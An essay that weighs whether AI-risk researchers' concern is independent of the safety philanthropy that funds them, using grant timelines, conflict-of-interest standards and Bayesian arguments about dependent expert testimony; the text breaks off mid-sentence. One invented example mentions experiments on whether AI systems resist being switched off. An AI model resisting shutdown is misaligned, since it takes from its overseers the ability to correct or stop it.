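# What the timing of grants and statements shows about whether researchers' concern over AI risk was independent

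## The dispute over who paid for AI risk concern

AI risk concern is the stated view that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers who hold this view work at universities, at AI companies, and at nonprofits funded largely by people who share it. The private donors and foundations that give money to reduce the risk are usually called safety philanthropy. Critics, who now include senior members of the US government, argue that this money explains the researchers' concern, while the researchers and their funders reply that the concern came before the money.

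Much of the quarrel is about effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how their money and time can do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to a giving pledge that two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded in 2009. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. A large part of the movement later turned to AI, reasoning that a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent every future generation from existing.

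### The critics' argument

Without the rhetoric, the argument runs like this:

1. Researchers who state AI risk concern have taken money from safety philanthropy.
2. The donors behind that money hold the same concern.
3. So the researchers' agreement is not independent.

Both sides accept that many of the researchers received money from donors who are worried about AI risk. The conclusion that the researchers' concern was not independent also assumes that they would not have held or voiced it if the money had gone elsewhere, an assumption critics seldom state. Dates matter because this is a claim about causes. A grant received in 2017 cannot have caused an essay written in 2014, though the hope of a grant might have.

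Critics often add a milder charge of conflict of interest, a financial tie that creates a risk of bias whether or not any bias occurs. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes this charge against SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies and whose main funder was an early investor in one of them, Anthropic. The article argues that in the drug industry such a tie would have to be disclosed even if every rating were harsh. This charge could be right even if the numbered argument fails, because it does not depend on what anyone would have believed without the money.

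### The funders

The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Besides AI, it funds malaria vaccines, farm-animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 and led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, has mostly given out money from wealthy donors. Elon Musk made the first large donation, and in 2021 the institute received a cryptocurrency gift then worth about $665 million.

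The FTX Future Fund was the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, donates as an individual. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute, is the main funder of SaferAI, and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in May 2021. Moskovitz invested in the same round. Two of the most prominent safety donors have therefore owned part of a company that builds the technology they worry about, though Moskovitz has promised to put any returns back into philanthropy.

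### When the money became available

Before 2015, there were almost no grants for research on AI risk. A handful of organisations did have funding, among them the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks of rapid AI progress when the foundation began funding the area.

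In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, that called for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then pledged $10 million. By July the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015).

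Open Philanthropy had made only a brief first study of AI risk in 2015. It committed to the area on 6 May 2016, when its co-founder Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority that year. The area appealed to the foundation partly because so few others were funding it. In a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that the foundation knew of no similarly large private funder apart from Musk, who had turned his attention to the newly founded OpenAI. Lifeboat's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the foundation's total giving on the issue at about $7.5 million by October, of which $5.5 million went to a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell.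 In 2017 the foundation made a single grant of $30 million to OpenAI, four times that total.

FTX funding started and ended within a year. One of the fund's larger grants, $17.9 million, went to Longview Philanthropy, which advises other donors. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts the fund's grants announced up to August 2022 and warns that its total may be too high, because the fund may never have paid many of them. Dating the money's influence therefore requires separating promises made in the spring of 2022 from payments, since some recipients may have received only a promise.

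By 2026 the funding was far larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It approved $160 million for one new research organisation, Resolution, and agreed to back an institute for mathematicians 12 days after first discussing it.

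More funding may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. His projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and Anthropic has since done so.

Philanthropy is no longer the only source of funding for work on AI risk. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that government funding overtook it around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and other countries set up national institutes. A researcher who wanted to work on AI risk in 2024 therefore had a choice of funders that a researcher in 2016 did not. A surge in Coefficient's funding in 2026 may since have put philanthropy ahead again.

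### Who presses the argument

An early and detailed version of the argument was Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which covered more than a dozen policy fellows working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks on salaries funded by Open Philanthropy. Their formal sponsor was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that the foundation had effectively created the year before. Politico also listed the foundation's grants to research bodies: $15.5 million to RAND in the spring of 2023, $97 million over several years to a technology centre at Georgetown University, and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which a few months later organised a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

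Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown told Politico they thought that talk of extinction would draw lawmakers away from the harm AI systems were already doing, such as bias and misinformation. They also thought that the licensing rules some grantees favoured would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. The critics of 2026 share the academics' suspicion of the money but little else, and mostly fear that safety rules will hold back American AI companies.

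Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has done the most to quantify that suspicion. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how her mapping of the field traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the field was "top down" and not a grassroots movement. In October 2026 she published a new map totaling about $2.9 billion.

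A figure like that has to be broken down by type of work and by date before it can help show whether anyone's concern was independent. The earlier map covered hundreds of entities, from university laboratories to nonprofits and blogs. A sum over such different recipients combines technical research, policy work, training and public campaigning, and most technical research consists of experiments and proofs without a public warning. The sum also doesn't show when the money was given. Coefficient's own commitments for 2025 and 2026 exceed $1.3 billion. If the new total includes them, a large part of it is too recent to have paid for anything a researcher said in 2023 or before.

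Rival totals are larger and less strictly defined. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, estimated in a report that $5.9 billion had already been spent and another $37.8 billion pledged. The New York Post covered the report, and *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes it. The $5.9 billion is nearly four times what Coefficient expects to have committed to AI safety from 2024 to 2026, so most of it must have come from other donors or earlier years, or gone to other causes.

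David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Donald Trump, brought Weiss-Blatt's research into politics. In November 2025 he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for American distrust of AI, citing a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms. The poll is weak evidence because two countries can differ in their view of a technology for many reasons, and because it surveyed the general public, while the argument about independence concerns researchers. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors pay to study.

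In September 2026 the complaint became something close to government policy. Several heads of AI companies had just called for slower development, and the administration responded by attacking the movement it held responsible. Scribner (2026) reported the first attacks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described a wider online effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump was circulating in the White House. In it, the adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". Curi and Caputo (2026),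 in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained the memo and found that much of it was about shrimp welfare, veganism and the personal ties around Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Most of these attacks concern what effective altruists believe. Few state the premises of the argument about funding, and an official's distaste for an ideology does not show that anyone was paid to adopt it.

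Writers who try to trace the funding have trouble with the dates. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in the conservative student paper the Stanford Review, covered that summer's events, including the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon and an open letter for a slowdown signed by about 1,300 employees of AI companies. The signatories were paid by the companies they wanted to slow down. To connect the letter to Bankman-Fried, Wang noted that Page Hedley, a leader of one of the two nonprofits that gave it organisational support, had been a director at Longview, which had received FTX money. But Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, and FTX had collapsed in 2022.

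The question also interests people outside Trump's circle. Josh Marshall, who founded the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, raised it there in October 2026 in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* He was struck by how many people from the same few overlapping movements both build AI and warn about it.

### The defenders' answer

The defenders' case rests first on the order of events. When the researchers signed their letter in January 2015, there was hardly any money to influence them, and Musk gave the letter as the reason for his pledge. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which Siegel (2015) reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. On this account, the researchers influenced the donor. Karnofsky's 2016 essay supports this account. The foundation's staff had found substantial,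 though far from universal, concern about catastrophic accidents in conversations with people in the field. Karnofsky also thought that academic AI gave researchers little incentive to engage with the subject, which would mean that those who raised it early had little to gain.

This argument has two weaknesses. The 2015 letter called for AI that was robust and beneficial, so a person could sign it without thinking extinction likely. Also, Tallinn, who was already wealthy and had a view on AI risk, co-founded the institute that issued it. The letter was therefore more closely connected to money than the argument suggests, even if none of that money went to the signatories.

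Defenders can also point out that the overlap between donors and researchers would exist if no grant had ever changed a mind. A foundation that wants to end malaria pays people who think malaria worth ending, and nobody infers that it bought their opinion. Nor is a safety grant the obvious thing for a mercenary to chase. Berger's letter to Coefficient's supporters complains that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both called for a slowdown in September 2026, do not need grants. (Critics suspect them of other motives, such as rules that would shut out smaller rivals, but that is a different charge.)

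The foundation denies that it asks the people it funds to agree with it. In 2024 it wrote that its staff and grantees often disagree about AI and that it has no institutional view. A spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that the foundation funded many policy researchers who did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe, and that neither it nor Horizon screened fellows for their beliefs. Politico then found a document from August 2022 in which the foundation wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The foundation also said in the document that it did not require any particular worldview, so the document does not prove that fellows were screened for their beliefs, but it casts some doubt on Levine's denial.

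Berger is an unusual but fairly good source of evidence that concern over AI risk was independent of funding. For years he ran the foundation's work on global health while colleagues funded AI safety, and he writes that he was at first sceptical that their work was as important or as tractable as they believed. He says he changed his mind because the measured abilities of AI systems kept rising year after year, when he had half expected them to stall. If that is accurate, he was persuaded by the technology rather than by working for the largest funder in the field, but his account calls for some caution because he is a chief executive recalling how he came to share his own organisation's view.

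The answer is strongest for people who had voiced concern before 2015, and weaker for those who entered the field through institutions that the money built. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 each, and Coefficient Giving, citing the programme, reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These people received training, a stipend and a professional community at about the same time, and defenders would have to show for each person that the concern came first.

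## What it means for a concern to be independent

People on both sides use the word "independent" to mean three things, and an argument that works for one often fails for the others. Suppose a graduate of a safety training programme could prove with old emails that their concern came before the stipend. That would answer the charge that the money produced the concern, but it wouldn't show whether the stipend now gives the graduate a reason to slant what they say, or whether an outsider who has already heard ten similar researchers learns anything from an eleventh.

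### Three senses of independence

A researcher's concern has causal independence if the researcher would have held it without receiving or expecting the money. Nobody can directly observe what the researcher would have believed in that case, so people have to infer it from other evidence, such as the dates of grants and statements.

A researcher is evidentially independent of others if the researcher's agreement adds evidence beyond what the others' agreement already gave. The same researcher can be independent of one colleague but not of a former teacher whose arguments they simply repeat.

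Medicine has a careful definition of conflict of interest. In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, defined it in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a researcher, the primary interest is the integrity of the research. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or students. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but the committee did not think it necessarily more corrupting than other secondary interests.

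A researcher who studies AI risk on a grant from a foundation that considers the risk serious has a conflict of interest, even if the grant influences nothing. So does an engineer who owns shares in an AI company and says the risk is small. Neither has necessarily done anything wrong, because a conflict of interest is a fact about a person's situation.

The National Academies committee expected two objections to conflict-of-interest rules. The first is "I would never let money influence me", which misses the point, because outsiders can seldom establish anyone's motives and the rules exist so that they don't have to. The second is "judge my results and not my finances". The committee replied that many of the people who depend on a professional judgement can't assess it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. This reply is especially strong for forecasts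 of human extinction, because nobody can check them against the outcome in time for the check to be useful.

A few invented people show how the three senses come apart.

Suppose a professor warns about AI in 2012 with no funding for the subject, then in 2018 accepts a grant from a safety philanthropy to work on it. The concern is causally independent of the grant, provided the professor wasn't already hoping for one in 2012. But from 2018 the professor has a conflict of interest, which matters for later judgements such as how urgent the problem has become or which research deserves more money.

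A student comes to believe in AI risk at a retreat that a donor paid for, loses touch with everyone there, and goes to work for a bank. The student now has no conflict of interest, but would not hold the belief without the donor's money.

In a hypothetical case, a sceptic takes a well-paid fellowship in AI safety for the salary and spends the year testing whether AI systems resist being switched off. The results are alarming and the sceptic becomes concerned, but would have remained sceptical if they had been reassuring. The concern is not causally independent of the money, because without it the sceptic would not have run the experiments or become concerned. The concern may still have high evidential value, because it rests on experiments that nobody else had run.

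Suppose two friends who have never received money from anyone in the field read the same book about AI, find it convincing and repeat its argument. But someone who has heard one of them learns almost nothing more from hearing the other. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two acquaintances who both predict a thunderstorm. It matters a good deal whether each worked it out separately or both heard the same forecast on the radio.

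Pilditch and colleagues distinguish several ways in which sources can depend on one another. Two doctors may agree on a diagnosis because they read the same test results, talked to each other, or had the same training, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone. In experiments, ordinary people tend to underestimate how much shared evidence makes a second opinion redundant, but they judge the effect of shared backgrounds rather better. If that carries over to AI risk, people may pay too much attention to a shared donor relative to a shared book.

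### When a second expert adds evidence

In the standard treatment of this problem, *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who can't follow the technical arguments should choose between experts who disagree. Goldman objects to one obvious method, counting the experts on each side, and begins with the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right and each follower is therefore usually right too.

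The general argument uses likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, and a novice who makes the observation should multiply the odds on the hypothesis by that ratio. Call the hypothesis H and the experts X and Y. When both assert H, the ratio for the pair is a product of two fractions:

[P(X asserts H | H true) ÷ P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H true) ÷ P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H false)]

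Everything Y contributes is in the right-hand fraction. If Y is a blind follower, both of its terms are 1 and the novice is left with X's ratio alone. The same happens with a much less slavish follower. Suppose Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, but is no more likely to do so when H is true than when it is false. The terms are again equal and cancel. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. So Y adds evidence for H only if

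P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H true) > P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H false)

Goldman states the condition for independence in terms of what experts believe. In a dispute about funding, it is better to apply it to what they say, because an outsider hears only their statements, and people can be paid to say things they don't believe.

Y can meet the condition in two ways. Y may reach H without relying on X, as when two laboratories run separate experiments. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for flaws that X never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. Readers of the same book can therefore be partly independent of each other if they could have rejected it. If Berger's account of his change of mind is accurate, he reached his view independently of his colleagues at Coefficient Giving, but only partly, since they were watching the same AI systems.

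In an invented example, a novice thinks H has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each expert asserts H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 2.67. Hearing X assert H raises the novice's probability to 23%. If Y is independent of X, hearing Y assert H as well multiplies the odds by 2.67 again and raises the probability to 44%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that someone is paying Y to assert H whatever the truth. If H is true, Y asserts it with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9. If H is false, the figure is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.65. Y's ratio drops to about 1.38, and the pair together raise the novice only to 29%. Other degrees of suspicion give these results:

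| What the novice thinks of Y | Y's likelihood ratio | Probability of H after hearing both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of X | 2.67 | 44% |
| 10% chance that money dictates Y's statement | 2.22 | 40% |
| 50% chance | 1.38 | 29% |
| 90% chance | 1.05 | 24% |
| Certainty | 1 | 23% |
| Unpaid, but repeats whatever X says | 1 | 23% |

An unpaid researcher who only repeats other people's views provides weaker evidence than one who has an even chance of having been paid to express them. A critic who checks researchers' funding but ignores what they have read will therefore misjudge some of them badly. Suspicion of payment also weakens the evidence only when Y asserts H. If Y declines to assert H, then nobody has successfully paid Y to assert it, so Y's silence counts for as much as any other expert's. In the example, that silence lowers the novice's confidence in H from 23% to 8%, as it would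 if nobody suspected payment.

The example also shows what is most worrying about a small circle of donors: concentrated funding can make a second expert's agreement less informative than it would be if the same amount of money came from scattered sources. If the novice thinks there is a 50% chance that X has been bought, and the same for Y, hearing from X alone now raises the novice's confidence from 10% to only 13%. Hearing from both raises it to 18% if any payments would have come from separate donors. If a single donor has bought either both or neither, it reaches only 14%, so Y adds barely one percentage point. All of this assumes that money dictates what the person says, which critics have to show separately.

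These formulas can't realistically be filled in with real numbers. Pilditch and colleagues argue that the usual Bayesian methods work for a handful of sources but break down for networks whose sources also talk to one another. People who work on AI risk talk to one another constantly. Pilditch and colleagues also point out that dependence can sometimes help. Repeated readings from one instrument can be more informative than single readings from two, because consistency is a sign that the instrument is measuring something rather than producing noise.

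Other philosophers dispute the principle itself. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but holds that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey has made a more specific objection, which Barnett sets out in *Belief Dependence* with the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is, so his answer adds a little support to hers. This seems right, but it fits Goldman's inequality well enough, because a copier who chooses whom to copy with some care is more likely to end up with a true answer than a false one.

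Barnett accepts much of Lackey's point about careful copiers but still thinks dependent opinions can be worthless as additional evidence, even when everyone is rational and nobody has copied. In Barnett's example, Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell it from the way the chicken struts. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies either. If Dawn judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker should think the chances about even, because the millions are all reporting the result of one method. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing to another person's if you could have predicted it with certainty from theirs.

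A large number of signatures on either side of the debate over AI risk may be weak evidence. If a cohort of trainees have all learned the same chain of reasoning, their agreement may be little more evidence than the opinion of one trainee, even if they all apply it without error. The same goes for a thousand engineers who dismiss the risk with the same argument, regardless of who paid either group.

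### The source of a view and its truth

It is a genetic fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because of where it came from. If a foundation paid someone to announce that 17 is prime, 17 would still be prime. Likewise, a researcher who warns about AI only for the salary might be right, and might have sound arguments.

In the worked example, if the novice becomes certain that Y is a mouthpiece, the probability of H only falls back to 23%, where it stood after X's statement alone. Y's statement would count against H only if Y were more likely to assert H if it were false than if it were true. That could happen if donors had to pay people to say false things but not true ones, but a critic would need evidence for it. Without that evidence, a discovery about funding can at most cancel the support that the person's statement had given.

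This matters more the more the listener was relying on the person's word. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the rationality forum LessWrong, argues that someone who knows an authority's opinion still wants to hear the arguments, but someone who fully knows the arguments has very little left to learn from the authority. A mathematician who has checked a proof about AI systems has no need to ask who funded it, and another laboratory can rerun an experiment. But a statement that AI is more likely than not to kill everyone rests partly on judgement that its author can't fully write down, and most of the people who hear it couldn't assess the written part anyway. The funding is therefore most relevant to the public warnings and least relevant to much of the technical work.

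Even sound arguments can mislead if someone has an incentive to collect only those that support one conclusion. Goldman notes that a whole research community might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to improve its funding prospects, and that a novice would find this very hard to detect. He cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

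A gap that large is a good reason to ask about money. It doesn't show which of the company studies were wrong, if any were, and companies may have chosen to sponsor trials of drugs that already looked promising. The size of the gap also doesn't carry over to philanthropy, because a drug company earns revenue from a favourable result, whereas a foundation has no product that sells better if AI turns out to be dangerous. The two fields are more alike for researchers who want next year's grant.

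### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

If money can make a person's statements less credible, should it also make that person less confident in them? Philosophers have debated the general version of this question for some time, usually without mentioning money. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) distinguishes the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. In his example, he believes a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both part of the cause of his belief and a reason to think it true. Many causes of belief are not reasons to think the belief true.

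The best-known case is G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction is roughly between statements that are true because of their meaning and statements that are true because of the facts. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

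One response is to dismiss the worry, as the philosopher of law Ronald Dworkin did. He held that a person with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. At the other extreme, one could give up every belief that has an irrelevant cause, but that would leave very few. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* gives an example of why this goes too far. People raised by flat-earthers would believe that the earth is flat, and that is no reason for anyone else to doubt that it is round.

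Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, looks for a rule between these extremes. In her main example, experimenters show volunteers a video and then data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The volunteers leave convinced that pets help. The experimenters later email them to say that half the videos contained hidden images that biased viewers towards a particular reading of the data, and that they can't disclose who saw which. A volunteer can't sensibly reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it works, so I must have seen the harmless video." That reply assumes the belief is correct, which the email has given the volunteer reason to doubt. The volunteer has to set aside the belief and the arguments for it, ask how likely a mistake is on other grounds, and lower their confidence accordingly.

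The experimenter might also have seen a biased video at some time, but she has no such duty, because for her this is merely possible, while the volunteer has evidence that it is about 50% probable. The difference matters for Vavova because she holds that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She rejects the stricter rule that people must revise unless they can independently prove themselves reliable, because nobody could do so for all their beliefs at once.

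White is more doubtful that irrelevant causes give a separate reason to question a belief. He thinks Cohen should be troubled that well-informed people at Harvard disagree with him, and that where he went to graduate school gives him no further reason for doubt. If White is right, a funded researcher should worry that capable AI researchers think the risk is small, but needn't also worry about the grant. Vavova replies, fairly convincingly, that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, there would be reason to doubt it even though nobody disagreed. Similarly, if a donor had funded every researcher in a field and won them all over, their unanimity would not be a sign that nothing had gone wrong.

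Vavova's rule can be applied to funding. A funded researcher who defends their concern by saying that they have studied the arguments and found them sound has made the volunteer's mistake. Under the rule, the researcher should set those arguments aside and look for other evidence, such as whether people with the same training but no such funding reach the same view about as often. If they do, the grant gives little reason for doubt. If concern is much more common among the funded, that looks like the split between Oxford and Harvard, although funders who chose people already concerned would produce the same pattern. Vavova also allows that Cohen could have worried less if he had known that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic than Oxford's. A researcher on a modest grant might similarly argue that critics who hold shares in AI companies are more likely to be swayed by money.

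The sceptic who took the fellowship for the salary passes this test. The money caused the belief, but only by paying for experiments that could have come out either way. A debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from, must do more than identify a cause. Its usual first premise, as given in *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, is that the process behind the belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. For a funded researcher, this would mean that the two terms in Goldman's inequality are equal.

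Critics have to pass the same test. *Debunking biased thinkers* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines how people discount testimony by attributing a bias to whoever disagrees with them. Its examples include a listener who downgrades what climate researchers say because industry funds them, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who kept his political views despite Robert Nozick's disagreement partly because he regarded Nozick as biased. The first listener can point to a financial tie, but a tie establishes only a conflict of interest. Money might have shaped a researcher's view, but that is equally possible for nearly everyone who does research for a living. The calculation with X and Y needed a probability, and the result changes a good deal between 10% and 90%. Critics seldom offer one, and the dates of statements and grants are among the few public records from which anyone could start to estimate it.

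## When the statement came before the money

A grant can't have produced a warning that was already public when the grant was made. Critics have no answer to this part of the defenders' case, but it covers less than defenders often suppose.

Epidemiologists use the same principle. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) sets out nine things to consider before concluding that an exposure causes a disease, including which came first. Hill thought this question might matter particularly for diseases that develop slowly. An odd diet might lead to an illness, or the early stages of the illness might lead to the odd diet. If tuberculosis is common in some trade, the work may spread the infection, or people already prone to it may choose that kind of work. Concern about AI also tends to develop slowly, and people who have begun to feel it may look for a job that pays them to act on it.

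Hill did not mean the nine points as rigid rules, but order in time is special among them because an exposure that began after the disease can't have caused it, however strongly the two are correlated.

### What an earlier statement rules out

If a researcher stated a concern before receiving a grant, that grant can't have converted them to it. An earlier grant from another donor might have, and so might colleagues whom donors were already paying. This reasoning also covers only the views the researcher had stated by then. Suppose someone called AI safety worth studying in 2012, took a grant in 2016, and called AI a threat to humanity in 2018. The timing doesn't rule out that the grant led to the 2018 view.

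Four other explanations fit a statement that came before the money. The researcher may have made it in the hope of getting a grant (anticipation). The funder may have looked for people who already held the view (selection). The grant may have kept the researcher talking about a danger they would otherwise have dropped (sustaining). A book, an impressive new AI system or something else may have worried both the researcher and the funder (common cause).

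| Explanation | Order it predicts | Can it explain a statement made before the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Grant, then statement | No |
| Anticipation | Prospect of money, then statement, then a grant if one comes | Yes |
| Selection | Concern, then grant | It explains the grant but not the statement |
| Sustaining | Statement, then grant, then further statements | It explains only the later statements |
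| Common cause | Third factor, then statement and grant in either order | Yes |

Funding could have produced a statement made before the grant only if the researcher spoke in anticipation of the money. If the funder chose the researcher for a concern they already held, the concern helps explain the grant. If the same source led both researcher and funder to worry, the researcher's concern is still causally independent of the funder, but their statement may be weaker evidence, as with the two friends who had read the same book.

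A researcher may express concern in the hope of getting a grant, or a funder may choose a researcher who was already concerned. Both leave nearly the same public record, a statement followed by a grant from somebody who approved of it. To tell them apart, one has to know what money the researcher could have hoped for when making the statement.

### How much an earlier statement is worth

The likelihood ratio from the previous section can show how much this matters. Call a researcher money-driven if their concern lacks causal independence. An onlooker who learns that the statement came first should then update as follows:

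odds of independence afterwards = odds beforehand × [P(statement first | independent) ÷ P(statement first | money-driven)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher whose concern is independent has a 0.8 probability of speaking before the first grant. The remaining 0.2 allows for people who become concerned for their own reasons after taking a funded job. Suppose the probability of speaking before the grant is 0.2 for a researcher motivated by money, since a few such people will speak early in the hope of getting one. An early statement is then four times as likely to come from a given independent researcher as from a given money-driven one, so an onlooker who began with even odds and sees an early statement ends up 80% confident that the concern was independent.

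The 0.2 depends heavily on how much money was available. In a year when foundations are known to pay people who worry about AI, a money-driven researcher has good reason to state the worry first and apply afterwards, so the figure might be 0.6. Before any such funder exists, it might be 0.02, which is still above zero because a person can hope for money that nobody has yet offered. The table gives the results for an onlooker who starts with even odds and for a critic who starts 90% sure that the researcher is money-driven.

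| Funding when the researcher spoke | P(statement first \| money-driven) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in independence, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No funder yet | 0.02 | 40 | 98% | 82% |
| Some funding | 0.2 | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| Grants common and expected | 0.6 | 1.33 | 57% | 13% |

In all three rows the researcher spoke before receiving a grant. That order should persuade even a hostile critic in the top row, but almost no one in the bottom row. The date of the researcher's own grant therefore matters less than defenders tend to assume. It is more useful to compare the date of the statement with when anyone could first have expected to be paid for it.

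*Bradford Hill Criteria*, a set of teaching slides on Hill's paper, adds the practical question of how long one thing came before the other. A long gap between a statement and a later grant is useful evidence mainly because the statement may date from a period without funders. A four-year gap from 2020 to 2024 would prove rather little, since safety philanthropy was active throughout, while a two-year gap starting in 2013 would prove more.

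The calculation also assumes that people agree on what counts as a statement. If any passing remark about dangerous machines counts, almost every AI researcher with a long career has made one. Suppose the probability of an early remark is 0.95 for independent researchers and 0.7 for money-driven ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.36, and a 50% prior probability of independence rises only to 58%. A defender who searches an archive for the earliest sentence that sounds worried will usually find one, so finding one should not count for much.

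### The many dates of a grant

The date of the money is just as hard to establish. A funder and a researcher may talk years before any award, and the grant process then includes an application, a decision, an announcement, several payments and perhaps a renewal. Which of these a writer picks as "the date of the grant" can change whether the statement or the money appears to have come first.

The Future of Life Institute's first grant round is a good example because its stages are well documented. It began in January 2015 with the Puerto Rico conference, Musk's pledge and a call for proposals. By March, the institute had received about 300 applications requesting a total of $100 million, according to *AI Risk Why and How*, a set of slides by Krakovna, one of the institute's founders. The organisers planned to give away about $6 million.

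GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) covers the next stages and explains why Open Philanthropy added its own money to the round. Open Philanthropy began at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. It told the institute around May that it planned to recommend at least $1 million, and a panel made the final choices in late June. The institute announced the winners in July in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, saying that most projects would start by September and could run for up to three years. Musk's share had to go out in equal parts over those three years.

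One of the winners was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, whose project on aligning machines with human values received $342,727. In March 2015 Russell gave an interview, which appeared in April as Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He argued there that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do enormous damage. Whether he said so before or after the money depends on the date one picks:

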